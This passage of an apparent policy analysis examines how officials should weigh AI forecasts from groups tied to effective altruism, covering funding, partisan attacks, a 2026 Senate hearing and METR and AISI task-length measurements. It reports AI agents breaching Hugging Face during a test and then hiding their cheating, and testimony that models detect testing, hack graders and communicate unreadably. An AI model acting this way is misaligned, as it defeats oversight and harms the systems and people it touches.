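The evidence that these groups select for belief consists mostly of people's career histories. Bak-Coleman describes the career of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy, directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy (a funder close to the movement), and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Hedley now runs Guidelight, which belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman has also mapped many such connections. He used AI extensively to assemble the map and asks readers to report mistakes, so officials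 should check the source for a connection before repeating it.

Wang's article in the student-run Stanford Review, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), makes this charge against the Forecasting Research Institute. Wang notes that Coefficient Giving supplies most of the institute's money, that Hedley advises it, and that it has an account on the Effective Altruism Forum. The funding is a serious point, though the forum account is trivial. Wang also ties Steven Adler, Guidelight's other founder, to the movement through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, but that institute promotes technological progress and is an unlikely employer for someone who expects AI to cause catastrophe.

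Even a complete map of careers would not show why the groups' staff worry about AI. Some people look for work measuring AI because they already worry about it, and others become worried by what they find after years of measuring it. Both paths would fill the groups with worried staff, even if no interviewer asked about beliefs. An investigator could separate selection from persuasion by comparing successful and rejected applicants for jobs and grants, but employers and funders seldom publish anything about the people they reject.

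The groups' forecasts also differ too much for the donors to be paying for a particular date. In April 2025 Kokotajlo went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to explain why AI might transform the world by 2027 or soon after. Later that month Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, in an episode called "AGI is still 30 years away". Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, had just started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, an aim many effective altruists consider reckless. Epoch AI's 2023 model had given a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this was an extrapolation of past trends and not the staff's overall view.

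The *AI 2027* forecasters also disagreed with one another and rewarded titotal for a critique posted on forums popular with effective altruists, which a group enforcing a doctrine would be unlikely to do.

But people who disagree by decades about when powerful AI will arrive can still share a conviction that it may be catastrophic, and critics object to this conviction. The best evidence on this charge comes from one of the accused groups, the Forecasting Research Institute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the institute's 2022 tournament, compared participants' long-range and short-range forecasts. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were, as people might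 if they spent most of their time with others who agreed with them.

Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely moved either side. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when events would not soon prove them wrong. This explanation applies to the sceptics too, so it gives officials reason to distrust confident long-range forecasts from both sides, but much less reason to distrust a forecast about next year.

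The Forecasting Research Institute also announced the tournament's results on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The results were awkward for the movement because the superforecasters put the risk from AI far below the experts' figure. An ideologically captured institute would have had a reason to delay or bury the results.

The claim that officials can't see the ideological bias is partly right. They can look up most of the funders, but not how much the money changed a finding. Published data help them check measurements, but are much less useful for checking a forecaster's judgment about how fast AI will speed up research.

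### Dismissing a claim and trusting it less

Even if every step of the argument held, that would not make the findings false. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Adelstein made this point when he told Roytburg that agreement from wealthy people "isn't an argument against" a risk being serious.

Some of the criticism commits this fallacy openly. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to METR partly because its chief executive has advocated open borders. A view about immigration has no obvious effect on how many tasks an AI agent completes. Likewise, Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. That is no reason to expect METR's measurements to be too high, though it may matter to a Republican who wonders whether METR would treat conservatives fairly.

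A bias that bears on the finding itself does justify lower trust, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that AI progress has or hasn't sped up this year. A neutral group would report a speed-up 80% of the time if there had been one and 20% of the time if there had not. After reading such a report, the official should be 80% sure. A group that leans towards alarm might report a speed-up 90% of the time when it was real and 45% of the time when it was not. The same report should then make the official 67% sure:

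0.9 / (0.9 + 0.45) ≈ 0.67

These percentages are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. The biased group's report is weaker evidence than the neutral group's, but it still shifts the official's estimate. It would provide no evidence only if the group reported a speed-up equally often whether or not one had happened, and few critics have tried to show that about any of the groups.

A reassuring report from the same group should count for more than usual. The alarmist group reports no speed-up 10% of the time when progress has sped up and 55% of the time when it hasn't. After such a report, the official's belief in a speed-up should drop to about 15%, compared with 20% after the same news from a neutral group. In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. The tools have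 improved since, but an official who suspected METR of alarmism had particularly good reason to believe that result at the time.

Discounting everything a group publishes by the same amount is therefore the wrong way to correct for bias, because it treats surprising results the same as predictable ones, and a measurement that others can recalculate the same as a guess about extinction.

### Testing for a tilt towards alarm

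If alarm pushes forecasts of AI's abilities upwards, those forecasts should have run ahead of events. To see what a comparison with events can establish, take a quantity that an alarmed forecaster would put too high, such as a benchmark score. The gap between forecast and outcome has three parts:

forecast − outcome = tilt + shared surprise + individual error

Individual errors should roughly cancel out over many unrelated questions, but the shared surprise doesn't. It is the amount by which events differed from what everyone expected. If AI improved faster than anyone expected, the shared surprise is negative and could hide a real tilt. An official can remove the shared surprise by comparing the suspected forecasters with others who answered the same questions. The tilt is the difference in the two groups' average gap between forecast and outcome, assuming that the other group had no tilt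 and was equally surprised.

Suppose a model scores 80 on a benchmark after worried forecasters predicted 70 and unworried ones predicted 55. The worried forecasters' prediction was 15 points higher than the others', but still 10 points too low. An official who had subtracted those 15 points to correct for the worried forecasters' ideology would have been 25 points too low.

This invented case resembles the real record. Most scored forecasts underestimated AI progress, and the AI experts, who were more worried than the superforecasters, underestimated it by less. An official who discounted the experts as alarmists would have made worse estimates on those questions. The record is also consistent with the finding by Karger and colleagues that worried people's short-range forecasts were not unusually extreme.

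The major exception is *AI 2027*. By its authors' own grading, events in 2025 moved more slowly than the scenario predicted, as critics would expect. The group's later forecasts underestimated how much AI was speeding up research, so its errors haven't all been in the same direction. On the evidence so far, officials have some grounds for assuming later dates than the scenario gives, but none for making the same adjustment to the groups' short-range forecasts in general.

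The comparison has limits. Most of the scored forecasts came from experts, superforecasters and survey respondents, not from donor-funded staff. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute could influence the results only by choosing the panel, the questions or how to report the answers. The test also can't cover the long-range forecasts where Karger and colleagues found the extremes.

A group could also pass the test perfectly and still mislead officials through its choice of subjects. If donors pay for a hundred careful measurements of AI's growing power and no measurements of its failures in welfare offices, each number may be right while the overall picture is lopsided. This is the strongest version of the charge, and it is closer to what the movement's critics on the left have argued.

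### Complaints from the other direction

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the movement's focus on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared it would distract legislators from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked what the claims were based on and how likely they were to come true. The forecasting groups exist largely to answer such questions, though he and they might not accept each other's answers.

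The broadest criticism of this kind came from the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). On this view, the hope that AI will bring utopia and the fear that it will kill everyone come from the same subculture. This criticism needs the same caution as Sacks's, since shared origins don't make a forecast false.

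RAND's spokesman answered the complaint about distraction by saying that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, which he thought might legislate on AI once and then move on. If he is right, legislators who hear mostly from one set of experts will write rules that mostly address the problems those experts study. To avoid this, they would have to ask for evidence on subjects the groups don't study. Trusting METR's chart less would not help, because the chart may be accurate.

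Other critics consider effective altruism too friendly to AI companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) calls the movement "too open to handing the future to AI" in its subtitle. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges praises METR for admitting this but argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

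In 2023 the dispute centred on licensing. Some experts funded by Open Philanthropy supported requiring a licence to develop advanced AI, which Raji argued would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that such rules would burden the largest companies most, and that the group's grantees were not after money. Politico found many experts who disagreed with him about the burden. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", even though his company was supposed to benefit.

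Sacks and Raji can't both be right about the movement's effect on the industry, but both of their complaints imply that forecasts will overstate AI's abilities. People who fear AI and people who sell it can both gain from the belief that it will soon be very powerful, so comparing forecasts with events tests for both biases at once. In assessments of a company's safety, the biases work in opposite directions, because an alarmed evaluator would overstate the danger and a friendly one would understate it. Officials should worry more about friendliness toward the company when reading METR's report on Anthropic, and more about alarm when reading a scenario about superintelligence.

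People in effective altruism mostly reply that the movement is too loose to have captured anything. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that it is good for the movement to have no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Robinson's organisation supports the movement without directing it, and he conceded that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand. These replies answer the claim that someone coordinates the groups' findings, but not the claim about selection, because like-minded funders and applicants can find one another without instructions. Without a leader, nobody can correct the movement's mistakes on its behalf either.

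### What the accusers stand to gain

The accusers have financial interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose industry would bear some of the cost of stricter AI rules. On 3 November 2025, shortly before the "Doomer Industrial Complex" post, he appeared on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm with large AI investments, where he and his hosts accused certain AI companies of seeking regulation to shut out competitors, according to a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). On 30 November the New York Times reported that he was shaping federal AI policy while keeping investments in the industry, a report Sacks disputed. The Newcomer Podcast's *OF COURSE, Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Has ALSO Invested In AI* (2025) discusses the story. Criticism also came from the right, with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, telling the newspaper that "the tech bros are out of control", as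 quoted in emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win* (2025).

Cruz represents Texas, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) states his interest openly, warning that European-style rules would hurt the state's emerging tech industry. Raji and Venkatasubramanian study the harms of AI already in use, so they compete with the movement for legislators' time and perhaps for grants. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the Stanford Review, invests in AI companies and wrote a book with Sacks in the 1990s.

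That last connection would be a poor reason to reject Wang's article, although it would taint the article by the standard Wang applies to the Forecasting Research Institute. Wang bases the claim that Coefficient Giving provides most of the institute's money on the institute's own disclosures, where an official can check it.

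## Party politics and the reception of forecasts

Politicians can damage a published forecast's credibility by presenting it as one side's position, even though this partisan framing doesn't change the forecast's accuracy. A Democrat could cite METR's chart as a reason to regulate AI companies, and a Republican could cite the same chart as proof that American companies are beating China.

Bias in the forecast itself is a separate problem. Bias affects how far forecasts miss, so officials can look for it by comparing them with outcomes. Partisan framing affects who believes a forecast. It is weak evidence of bias, because politicians often attack forecasts they would have attacked anyway. Suppose a politician would call a forecast alarmist 90% of the time if it were wrong and 85% of the time if it were right. An official who began with even odds that it was right should become only slightly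 more doubtful after hearing the attack:

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.49

An attack that identifies a mistake, as titotal's did, is much stronger evidence, whatever the critic's party.

### The campaign against effective altruism

Congress was already looking into AI risk when the Trump administration began its campaign. On 10 September 2026, Solender and Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was investigating how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face. Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry. On 11 September, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described separate demands for information by Republican and Democratic senators.

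Several AI leaders had also just called for slower development. On 14 September Trump responded on social media that fears about AI were a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) recounts that he then told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over". In the same few days the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks repeated his charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

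None of the officials disputed a particular measurement or forecast in these remarks. Trump's statement about robots is itself a forecast, but it has no date or probability, so nobody can score it. The officials said they worried that the safety movement would make the United States lose the AI race to China. That is a reason to oppose a policy some people base on the forecasts, but it has no bearing on whether AI will soon automate AI research. A defence official could believe the AI Futures Project's dates and conclude that the country should move faster.

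Forlini sees the rhetoric as an attempt to discredit public anxiety before it leads to legislation, and suggests that the anxiety has grown since the campaign began. The evidence is a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. One poll can't show growth, but this one suggests that the campaign had not persuaded most people.

In October Trump announced an AI task force, and by November he was speaking more mildly about AI risk, though he still opposed heavy regulation. An analyst who had dropped METR's chart from a September briefing to suit the political mood would have found it easier to include in November, though neither the earlier attacks nor the milder tone was evidence about the chart's accuracy.

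### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On 30 September, two weeks after the Defense Department's post, Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) names five witnesses: Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project; Chris Painter of METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm; and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation.

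Kokotajlo gave the senators reasons to trust him that had little to do with his group. In his opening statement, he said he had worked on forecasting AI at OpenAI and had resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He called the AI Futures Project "a small research nonprofit" and mentioned neither *AI 2027* nor the group's donors. He twice quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, once on how quickly researchers and engineers are coming to depend on AI models, and once on the possibility that models will seem to share their developers' goals when they don't. His time at OpenAI and his use of a current researcher's words made him harder to dismiss as an outside activist, and they were relevant to Hawley, whose dispute was with OpenAI.

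Kokotajlo also tied the forecast to an event the senators already cared about, an attack on Hugging Face by about a thousand agents. He warned that companies that automated their research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on AI-written explanations of what was going on. He expected misbehaviour to become harder to detect because models increasingly know when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are getting better at hacking the systems that grade them.

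Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents then spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test. Hobbhahn told senators that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, which is close to Kokotajlo's guess of even odds by the end of 2028.

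In Liu's account, Kokotajlo's description of AIs building other AIs led to a debate about China, not about whether 50% was the right figure. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China didn't. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, made nearly the same point. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. He then asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people couldn't clearly read, and Hobbhahn answered that this had already happened 12 months earlier.

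The senators could therefore take the forecast seriously without agreeing on what to do about it. But a debate about China leaves the forecast unexamined. A senator might have asked Kokotajlo how his group's earlier predictions had turned out, which would have been useful because they had overestimated the pace of change in some respects and underestimated it in others.

Kokotajlo offered the senators one claim they can test. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. He argued that if companies slowed down, their progress towards automating research would fall visibly below its trend, and that if it didn't, their talk of slowing down would be a way of capturing regulators or looking responsible. A sceptical senator could hold both the companies and Kokotajlo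 to that prediction.

### Divisions within the parties

A week before the hearing, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quoted three Republican senators who dismissed warnings from AI company insiders as self-interest. Ted Cruz, now chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. The remarks of these three and of the senators at the hearing show that party alone explains little about how senators respond to such warnings.

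| Senator | Party | Response to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Republican | Companies should pay for damage their AI causes |
| Joni Ernst | Republican | Keep developing AI with better safeguards, because China won't pause |
| Ted Cruz | Republican | Large AI companies want rules that shut out competitors |
| Rick Scott | Republican | Companies that ask for regulation don't want competition |
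| Ted Budd | Republican | Companies may be creating demand for their own security products, and should work on safety without slowing down |
| Andy Kim | Democrat | Companies may never report many of the incidents |
| Gary Peters | Democrat | Slowing down could hand China an advantage |
| Ruben Gallego | Democrat | China is unlikely to let AI agents run loose |

These are only the senators whom two reporters happened to quote, but Peters's position was closer to Ernst's than to Gallego's, and Hawley's was far from Cruz's. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for new AI regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House. He planned a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents.

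The senators who suspected the companies of self-interest had a fair objection to a chief executive who asks for licensing. The objection is weaker against METR, which takes no money from AI companies, and against Kokotajlo, who wants the government to restrain the companies he criticises. Senators who attribute all warnings to "the industry" miss this difference. Cruz sees suspicion of the companies as a reason to avoid regulation, while Hawley sees it as a reason to impose liability.

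On 16 September, two days after Trump's "hoax" post, seven House Democrats and three House Republicans released a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson and the minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the effort. The Republicans were Jay Obernolte of California, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

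The representatives based their case on incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, which people can accept without trusting a forecaster. They pointed out, for example, that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. One of the ten representatives was Valerie Foushee, whose office had released the Science Committee's 2023 letter criticising AI safety research. A legislator can doubt a field's research and still act on events, so a forecasting group that wants to reach both parties may do best to start from an event and explain what it implies for the forecast.

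The incidents are limited as evidence because most of the reports come from the companies. The representatives complained about "self-selected public reporting", and Kim raised the same problem at the hearing. If companies disclose only some incidents, a rise in reports could mean more misbehaviour by models or more candour by companies. Incidents also provide little evidence about dates. A minister cannot tell from a model's escape from a test in July 2026 whether research will be automated in 2028 or 2035.

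### The survey of national security officials

The widest evidence about officials' own views is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87% had served or were serving in the US government, including the defence and state departments, the intelligence agencies and Congress, with a median of ten years' service. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, adds that nearly half had served in the Defense Department. That department attacked effective altruism two weeks after the survey came out.

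Eighty-seven percent of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. One in four respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050. Sixty-three percent expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035.

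If all 111 answered the question about control, at least 80 of those who gave 10% or more must have been current or former officials, so the result can't come mainly from the academics in the sample. The answers were confidential, so officials could give views they might have avoided in public. Tkeshelashvili notes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the recent loss-of-control incidents came after the survey had closed, so the answers were not a reaction to them.

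The sponsor matters here, as it does for the forecasting groups. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in it, is an advocacy group that in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI models. Two of the four people who wrote up the survey work at the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey therefore does not give officials a source independent of the AI safety world, although the institute states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

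The sample is a bigger problem than the sponsor. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are a poor guide to the views of officials in general. According to the foreword, the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who chose to take part. In a random sample of 111 people, chance alone would move a result of 87% by about six points either way, and selection could move it much further.

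Suppose only half of national security officials would put the chance at 10% or more. To produce a survey result of 87%, those officials would have to be nearly seven times (0.87 / 0.13) as likely to take part as the others. That is a large difference for a survey of one profession, but it is conceivable when the survey is about AI and almost everyone who answered already works on it. The result is therefore good evidence that concern is common among officials who deal with AI, but poor evidence of how common it is in the Pentagon.

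The question is ambiguous. Some respondents may have thought of AI taking permanent control of the world, and others of a single agent escaping its operators, which happened within weeks of the survey closing. These different readings would help explain why the middle half of the answers covers 60 percentage points. An official who cites the 87% should give the question's wording and not report the figure as "87% expect AI to escape".

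Briefing writers also need to watch for results that change when they are restated. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Elsewhere, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their own threshold. These claims differ because a respondent who put both the risk and the acceptable level at 5% would count towards the 61% without believing that the risk exceeded their threshold.

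They are also reassured that officials' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project's model and the forecasting platform Metaculus. They attribute the overlap to a leap in capabilities that different groups have noticed. The officials could also have given similar dates because they had read the forecasts, as people who work on AI policy probably have. If so, the survey shows that officials in Washington had read the forecasts, but adds little evidence that the forecasts are right.

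Respondents shared one of Cruz's suspicions. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they worried that relying on AI companies' expertise made the government vulnerable to regulatory capture, and that the government could not verify the leading labs' claims. Outside measurement groups can partly remedy this, so an administration that discredits them along with effective altruism will depend more on the companies.

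### What each party cites

The survey covers a small group at a single moment. A much larger study examines how the two American parties used research over 25 years, though it ends before the AI boom. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (*Science*, April 2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang matched policy documents to the scientific papers they cite. They used 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The documents contained 424,199 scientific references in total.

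Both parties cite more science than they used to. The share of documents with at least one scientific reference rose from under 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020. But documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

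Committees cover different subjects, so the study also tracked the same committees as party control changed. When a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, it cited on average 196 more papers in the following two-year Congress. The researchers found no such jump in the Congresses before the change, which makes it more likely that party control caused the increase.

The parties also cite mostly different papers. Only 5–6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, compared with 12–13% when Furnas and colleagues shuffled the citations at random while keeping each party's and each paper's total the same. The gap remained among papers cited at least twice, which both parties could have cited. In Congress, 31% of these were cited by both parties, compared with about 59% after shuffling.

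Even documents on the same policy rarely shared sources. A minimum wage paper from the Urban Institute, on the left, mostly cited studies of how raising the wage affects the distribution of income. One from the Employment Policies Institute, on the right, mostly cited studies of lost jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both. Each think tank could have cited sound research accurately and still given its readers only part of the evidence. A legislator could do the same with AI by citing only METR's time horizons or only its trial in which AI tools slowed developers down.

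Some of this may have innocent explanations. Scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that interest Democratic legislators, which would give Republicans fewer useful papers to cite. Citations also don't show whether anyone read the paper before deciding. Furnas and colleagues tested two other explanations, that Republicans used hearings more for political messaging and that they relied more on witnesses not affiliated with universities or research bodies, and found no support for either.

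In a survey of about 3,500 political professionals, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Only 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted them completely. In the same survey, 61% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called the National Academies very trustworthy on public policy.

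Forecasting groups are usually advised to publish in journals or find university partners. Given these numbers, both would probably raise their standing more with Democrats than with Republicans, who also doubt the journals and universities themselves. In the Spanish trial, publication in a prominent journal likewise didn't overcome distrust of a study from the other political side. Open data may work better across party lines, because a Republican analyst can check a calculation without trusting the person who did it.

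Among papers that only one side cited, preprints made up a slightly larger share on the right. The share was 1.8% for Republican committees and 1.4% for Democratic ones, and 3.4% for right-leaning think tanks and 1.7% for left-leaning ones. These shares are small, and they exclude most of what forecasting groups publish, because a web page with a dataset doesn't count as a scientific paper. They give no reason to think that Republicans object to unreviewed work more than Democrats do.

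A Republican reader could question the study's own funding. Its funders included Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, both progressive organisations, along with the Alfred P. Sloan and Peter G. Peterson foundations. Furnas and colleagues have published their data and code, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis.

The parties share some research. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) examines the papers that both sides cite, and Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science* puts these at 6.7% of nearly 200,000 cited papers. Furnas told Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that Democrats and Republicans cite some of the same economists on tax, but have little in common on race, gender or climate resilience. In 2026 AI forecasting could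 still have become either shared or partisan evidence. Estimates of training compute resemble the kind of economics both parties use, but warnings of extinction had already acquired a partisan label.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, support for testing advanced AI has survived a change of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers dropped the subjects most likely to provoke a party argument, but the catastrophic risks they kept became the contested subject in Washington in 2026.

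The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Members from most of the political spectrum thus accepted a law whose enforcement depends partly on estimates of training compute. Lawmakers who later disagreed about the law's burden on European companies did not have to dispute how Epoch AI counts training operations.

Neither case resembles the American campaign of September 2026, but both concern institutions and laws, so they don't show how a Conservative or Socialist politician would judge a particular forecast. The study of citations covered only the United States. The Spanish trial gives reason to doubt that European politicians ignore the sender's political side. A forecasting group with no visible party ties may get a fairer hearing in London or Brussels than in Washington, as long as no large British or European party comes to see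 concern about AI as its opponents' cause.

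## Checking forecasts against academic, agency and company sources

An official who trusts neither party's account of a forecast can check whether anyone else has measured the same thing. Agreement from another source counts as corroboration if that source used its own data and has different incentives, because the two results are then unlikely to come from the same mistake or be biased in the same direction.

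### Reports that share a dataset

If a measurement of whether task length is growing fast is right 80% of the time, one result showing fast growth should move an official from even odds to 80% sure. If a second, equally reliable source runs its own test and gets the same result, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. If the second source reused the first one's data, it would have got the same result whether or not the first was right, so the official should still be 80% sure.

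Many cases fall in between. If there is an even chance that the second source would simply repeat the first one's result, the second report multiplies the odds by only 1.5:

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

The official should then be about 86% sure.

METR's data appear in much of what officials read about AI progress, often in work published by other organizations. The AI Futures Project first used METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, so a briefing that cited METR's chart and that forecast as two signs of fast progress would count the same measurements twice. The researchers overlap too. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* timeline model, is also an author of METR's first time-horizon paper and its November 2026 update. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher has published a simplified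 version of the AI Futures Project's model.

Reanalysing METR's data is still useful, because it can uncover mistakes in the statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR treats as known exactly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian, working with his Berkeley colleague Drew Nguyen, did not dispute the exponential growth either. But if METR had chosen unrepresentative tasks, both reanalyses would have had the same problem, and only somebody using other tasks could have found it.

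### How fast task length is growing

METR's own estimate of the doubling time depends on the tasks and years it uses. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. METR's estimate that the time horizon doubles every seven months came from that paper's 170 tasks.

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two sets shared most of their tasks, so an entirely different set could have changed the result more.

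Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own tasks. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete at a 50% success rate doubled roughly every eight months. AISI called this an upper bound, meaning that the true doubling time was probably shorter. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months at an 80% success rate.

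Lyptus Research, a private firm, applied METR's method to offensive hacking and timed ten security professionals. It found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Who measured | Tasks | Models released | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
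| METR, first task set | Software | 2019 to 2025 | 50% | 7 months |
| METR, second task set | Software | Since 2023 | 50% | 4.3 months |
| METR, second task set | Software | Since 2024 | 50% | 2.9 months |
| AISI, using METR's results | Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 2023 to 2025 | 50% | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
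| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

A briefing writer could pick rows from this table that make METR and AISI seem to agree closely or to differ by a factor of nearly three. The fair comparison covers the same period at the same success rate. AISI made that comparison by recalculating METR's doubling time, and got 4.2 months, compared with its own estimate of 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of about 7.3 at METR's rate and about 5.9 at AISI's.

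AISI has also tested models on software tasks, which are closer to METR's. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed tasks that would take an expert at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. On METR's second task set, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, two leading models from the first half of 2025, had 50% horizons of one hour and two hours respectively. AISI and METR therefore roughly agreed on how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

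No government has published an equivalent of METR's newest figure yet. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

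### Uncertainty in the rate and in the level

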